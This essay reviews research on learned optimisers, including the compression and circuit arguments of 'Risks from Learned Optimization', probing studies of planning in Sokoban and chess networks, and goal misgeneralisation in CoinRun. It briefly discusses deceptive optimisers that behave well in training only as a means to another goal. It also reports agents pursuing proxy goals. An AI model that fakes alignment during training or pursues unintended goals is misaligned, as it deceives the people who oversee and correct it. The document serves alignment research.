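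Hubinger and colleagues argue that limiting a policy's size will often lead to one that searches. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they call a trained model that does this a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

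"Risks from Learned Optimization" raised two worries: developers might produce a powerful search process without intending to, and that process might search for the wrong thing. Training usually can't distinguish the intended objective from another that leads to the same behaviour, as in the maze game where the cheese was always in the corner. In one of the paper's examples, every door in training is red, so an agent that looks for red objects instead of doors would score perfectly until it met blue doors. The paper's main concern was an agent that works out what its training rewards and behaves well only as a means to some other end. It did not treat any system that existed in 2019 as a dangerous learned optimiser.

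### Search as a short description

A search procedure can be much shorter than the list of actions it produces. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that trains on a single long maze. If a path-finding program takes 1,000 bits and each turn takes one bit to store, the list of turns is far shorter than the program for a route with 20 junctions, but five times as long for a route with 5,000. Training that selected for short descriptions might then produce an agent that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one.

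But the right-hand rule, at an illustrative 500 bits, is shorter than the path-finding program. A preference for short descriptions favours the shortest policy that completes the task, whether or not it searches. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of noughts and crosses, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. They expect search to be most useful in games such as chess and Go, where a single strategy, looking ahead, works in all of a vast number of positions.

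They also give a simple mathematical model of when training should produce a search. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. Building an algorithm that does x bits of searching in each situation uses up f(x) of them. The rest go into tuning the agent's responses directly, divided among N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training then chooses x to maximise

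(P − f(x)) / N + x

With P = 1,000 and f(x) = x² (both only illustrative), the best choices are:

| Situations (N) | Bits of search (x) | Bits of tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing to the total when there are two situations, but it more than triples the total when there are 100, because training builds the search once and the agent can use it in every situation.

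This result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. The model compares search with something like a lookup table and leaves out rules such as wall-following, which, like search, training has to build only once. It also omits network size, so it supports a link between search and varied training data, but not between search and small networks. Hubinger and colleagues present the model only as a toy, and note that training has to reach a search procedure through small improvements, though much of the procedure may need to be in place before it improves performance.

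*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that model size has two opposing effects. A larger model can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to find a learned optimiser among them if one would perform well. But a smaller model can represent only fairly simple functions, so training favours compressed policies that get the most performance out of limited capacity. The paper doesn't estimate which effect is stronger. The pressure to compress might matter most in networks with room for a search procedure but not for a lookup table, although Hubinger has also argued that larger models can be simpler.

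### A short program can need a large network

One way to find a route through a maze is to mark the exit, then mark every open square next to a marked one, and repeat until the marks reach the agent. The agent can then follow the marks back to the exit. The marking instruction needs to appear only once in a program, however many times it is repeated.

A neural network may need many more parameters than this suggests. Suppose one round of marking takes 100 weights and the route is 300 squares long. A recurrent network can reuse the same 100 weights in every round. An ordinary feed-forward network runs each layer once per decision, so it would need 300 copies, or 30,000 weights. Training would also have to learn each copy separately, because adjusting one layer doesn't change the others. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so a layer can't work on its own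 output within a single pass. Whether search is a compact policy therefore depends on the network's design.

Search also takes time. The marking procedure needs 300 rounds before the agent can move, while a stored answer needs only one lookup. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour learned optimisers and a penalty on computing time to discourage them. Removing layers from a network limits both description length and computing time, since it leaves fewer parameters and fewer steps in which to search.

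This led them to conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser, though they called this speculative. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logical operations without loops, so every repetition of a search needs its own part of the circuit. A circuit's size therefore reflects the total amount of computation, and its depth reflects the time it takes. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had posed a similar question about small circuits in 2018. In a blog post later in 2019, Hubinger argued that for some tasks even a minimal circuit would probably be a deceptive optimiser. That would make the conjecture false as a general rule, but it doesn't show that exceptions are common. Some tasks also seem to require search. For example, a circuit that has to find a route through any maze on a large grid would probably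 need something like the marking procedure, since a table of every possible maze would be enormous.

### The plan inside a Sokoban agent

Finding out whether an agent plans requires looking inside it. Researchers have done this in most detail with the recurrent Sokoban agent that Guez and colleagues designed. The agent learned from rewards, without being given a planning procedure or a model of how the game works.

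Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe took only 32 numbers from the agent's memory as input and had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than probes that read the board. Together, the memory probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

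A probe can detect information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

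| Layer altered | Walking, probe's patterns | Walking, random patterns | Pushing, probe's patterns | Pushing, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked much less often on average, though their results varied widely. The plans also improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from this extra time only once its plans had become easy to read.

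In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent with 1.29 million parameters and tested it on harder levels. Their probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they tried all the alternative directions and counted any that worked without obviously ruining the level.

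This agent sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, despite a penalty for every step. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circling. Its plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step while it circled, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other games. The circling therefore seems to give the agent time to plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it assigned a value to each of several plans and picked the best, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in that sense.

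A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights:

1. The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small groups of weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
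3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can replace it.
4. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 that carried these paths. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The agent had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a level of 40 by 40 after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend the paths by 1.4.

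Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a learned optimiser. The evidence that it plans is strong, but whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether it represents an objective. Targets raise the strength of a path and obstacles lower it, so path strength behaves somewhat like an estimate of how good a move is. In the 2025 study, these strengths helped select between competing paths, which is closer to search than anything the 2024 study found.

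The procedure is also compact, as the compression argument predicts, because a few groups of weights can plan for any board. But much of this compactness comes from the network's design, which applies the same weights to every square and repeats the layers three times per move. Planning doesn't seem to require that design, since both research groups also found signs of planning in a feed-forward residual network. However, Taufeeque and colleagues could reproduce only one of their main findings in that network.

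### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a much larger feed-forward network can also look ahead. They studied the neural network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the separate search that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller version didn't. The best line of play in each puzzle was at least three moves long, counting the moves of both players.

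The researchers replaced the network's activity for one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted where the third move would land in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

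Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several. Cruz also found evidence that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned expectations about good moves can override its look-ahead.

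This network's training also particularly favoured learning to look ahead. The network learned to copy the results of searches that an earlier version of the program had run, so its training data came from the kind of process that the researchers later looked for.

None of these studies shows that small size caused the planning, because none trained networks of several sizes to see which ones planned. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a smaller network failed to solve, so their evidence comes from cases where the larger network had an advantage. The Sokoban agent with 1.29 million parameters was probably too small to store solutions to its 900,000 training levels, which fits the idea that small size leads to planning. But the networks that Guez and colleagues compared were probably also too small to do this, and the larger one generalised better.

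### Going right instead of finding the coin

An agent can also learn the wrong compact rule without planning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

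The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because many coins lie in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, and the resulting agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent might have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

To find out what the agent was aiming for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The network had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin: going right when it chose actions, and reaching the wall when it predicted rewards. Langosco and colleagues note that their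 results don't demonstrate a learned optimiser. Going right doesn't require a search or an internal goal.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. The agent could then find coins anywhere in a level.

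Minimum description length suggests why such a small change could matter. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000. If an agent that only goes right misses the coin in 41 per cent of those, as in the 2023 test, it fails on about 820 training levels, and recording which ones takes nearly 7,000 bits. "Find the coin" therefore gives the shorter total description unless the rule itself is nearly 7,000 bits longer than "go right". When the coin is always at the end, "go right" has no failures to record, so it gives the shorter total description even if the rule is only one bit shorter.

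This calculation is only a rough guide, because the simple rule was more persistent in Langosco and colleagues' maze game. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region near the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Are the simplest goals usually the wrong ones?

Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour unintended goals in most cases. Many unintended goals fit the training data as well as the intended one does, so at least a few are likely to have shorter descriptions. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. A brain that pursued that goal directly would need a built-in description of genes, which early humans couldn't observe, whereas food and pain are much easier to detect.

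Limits on computing time could make this worse, because a substitute goal can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having them, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. So a time limit might make learned optimisers less likely to arise, but make any that do arise more likely to have the wrong goal.

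One reply is that counting the possible goals does little to help predict which one training will find. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2024 essay that similar reasoning would predict that large neural networks can't generalise, because most of the functions that fit the training data fail on new cases. Networks do generalise, which weakens the counting argument but doesn't show that training favours the intended goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned the wrong rule even though it generalised well to new levels with the coin in its usual place.

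The intended goal may also take few bits to describe if the network already represents it for other reasons. Suppose a network already needs 1,000 concepts. Selecting any one of them as a goal takes about ten bits, so simplicity hardly favours one over another. But an agent can go right in CoinRun without recognising coins, so pursuing the coin would require an extra concept.

By this reasoning, small networks may be more likely to learn the wrong goal, because they have less room for concepts that earn no additional reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a model too small to represent the intended objective accurately can pursue only an approximation of it. They call large capacity "both a blessing and a curse" because it makes this error less likely but a learned optimiser more likely.

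An agent can also learn an unintended goal for reasons other than the goal's simplicity. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this partly because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

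How simply a goal can be stated in English doesn't reliably predict which goal a network will learn either. In another test, the agent trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally short, but the agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 cases counted.

The Sokoban agent is a milder example of a simplified goal. Its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, but the strength of a path in its memory does not reflect the path's length. Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign because the agent usually takes the shorter route. The marks along a shorter route meet sooner, so that route can suppress the others before they are complete. The researchers could make the agent take the longer of two routes by interfering with this process.
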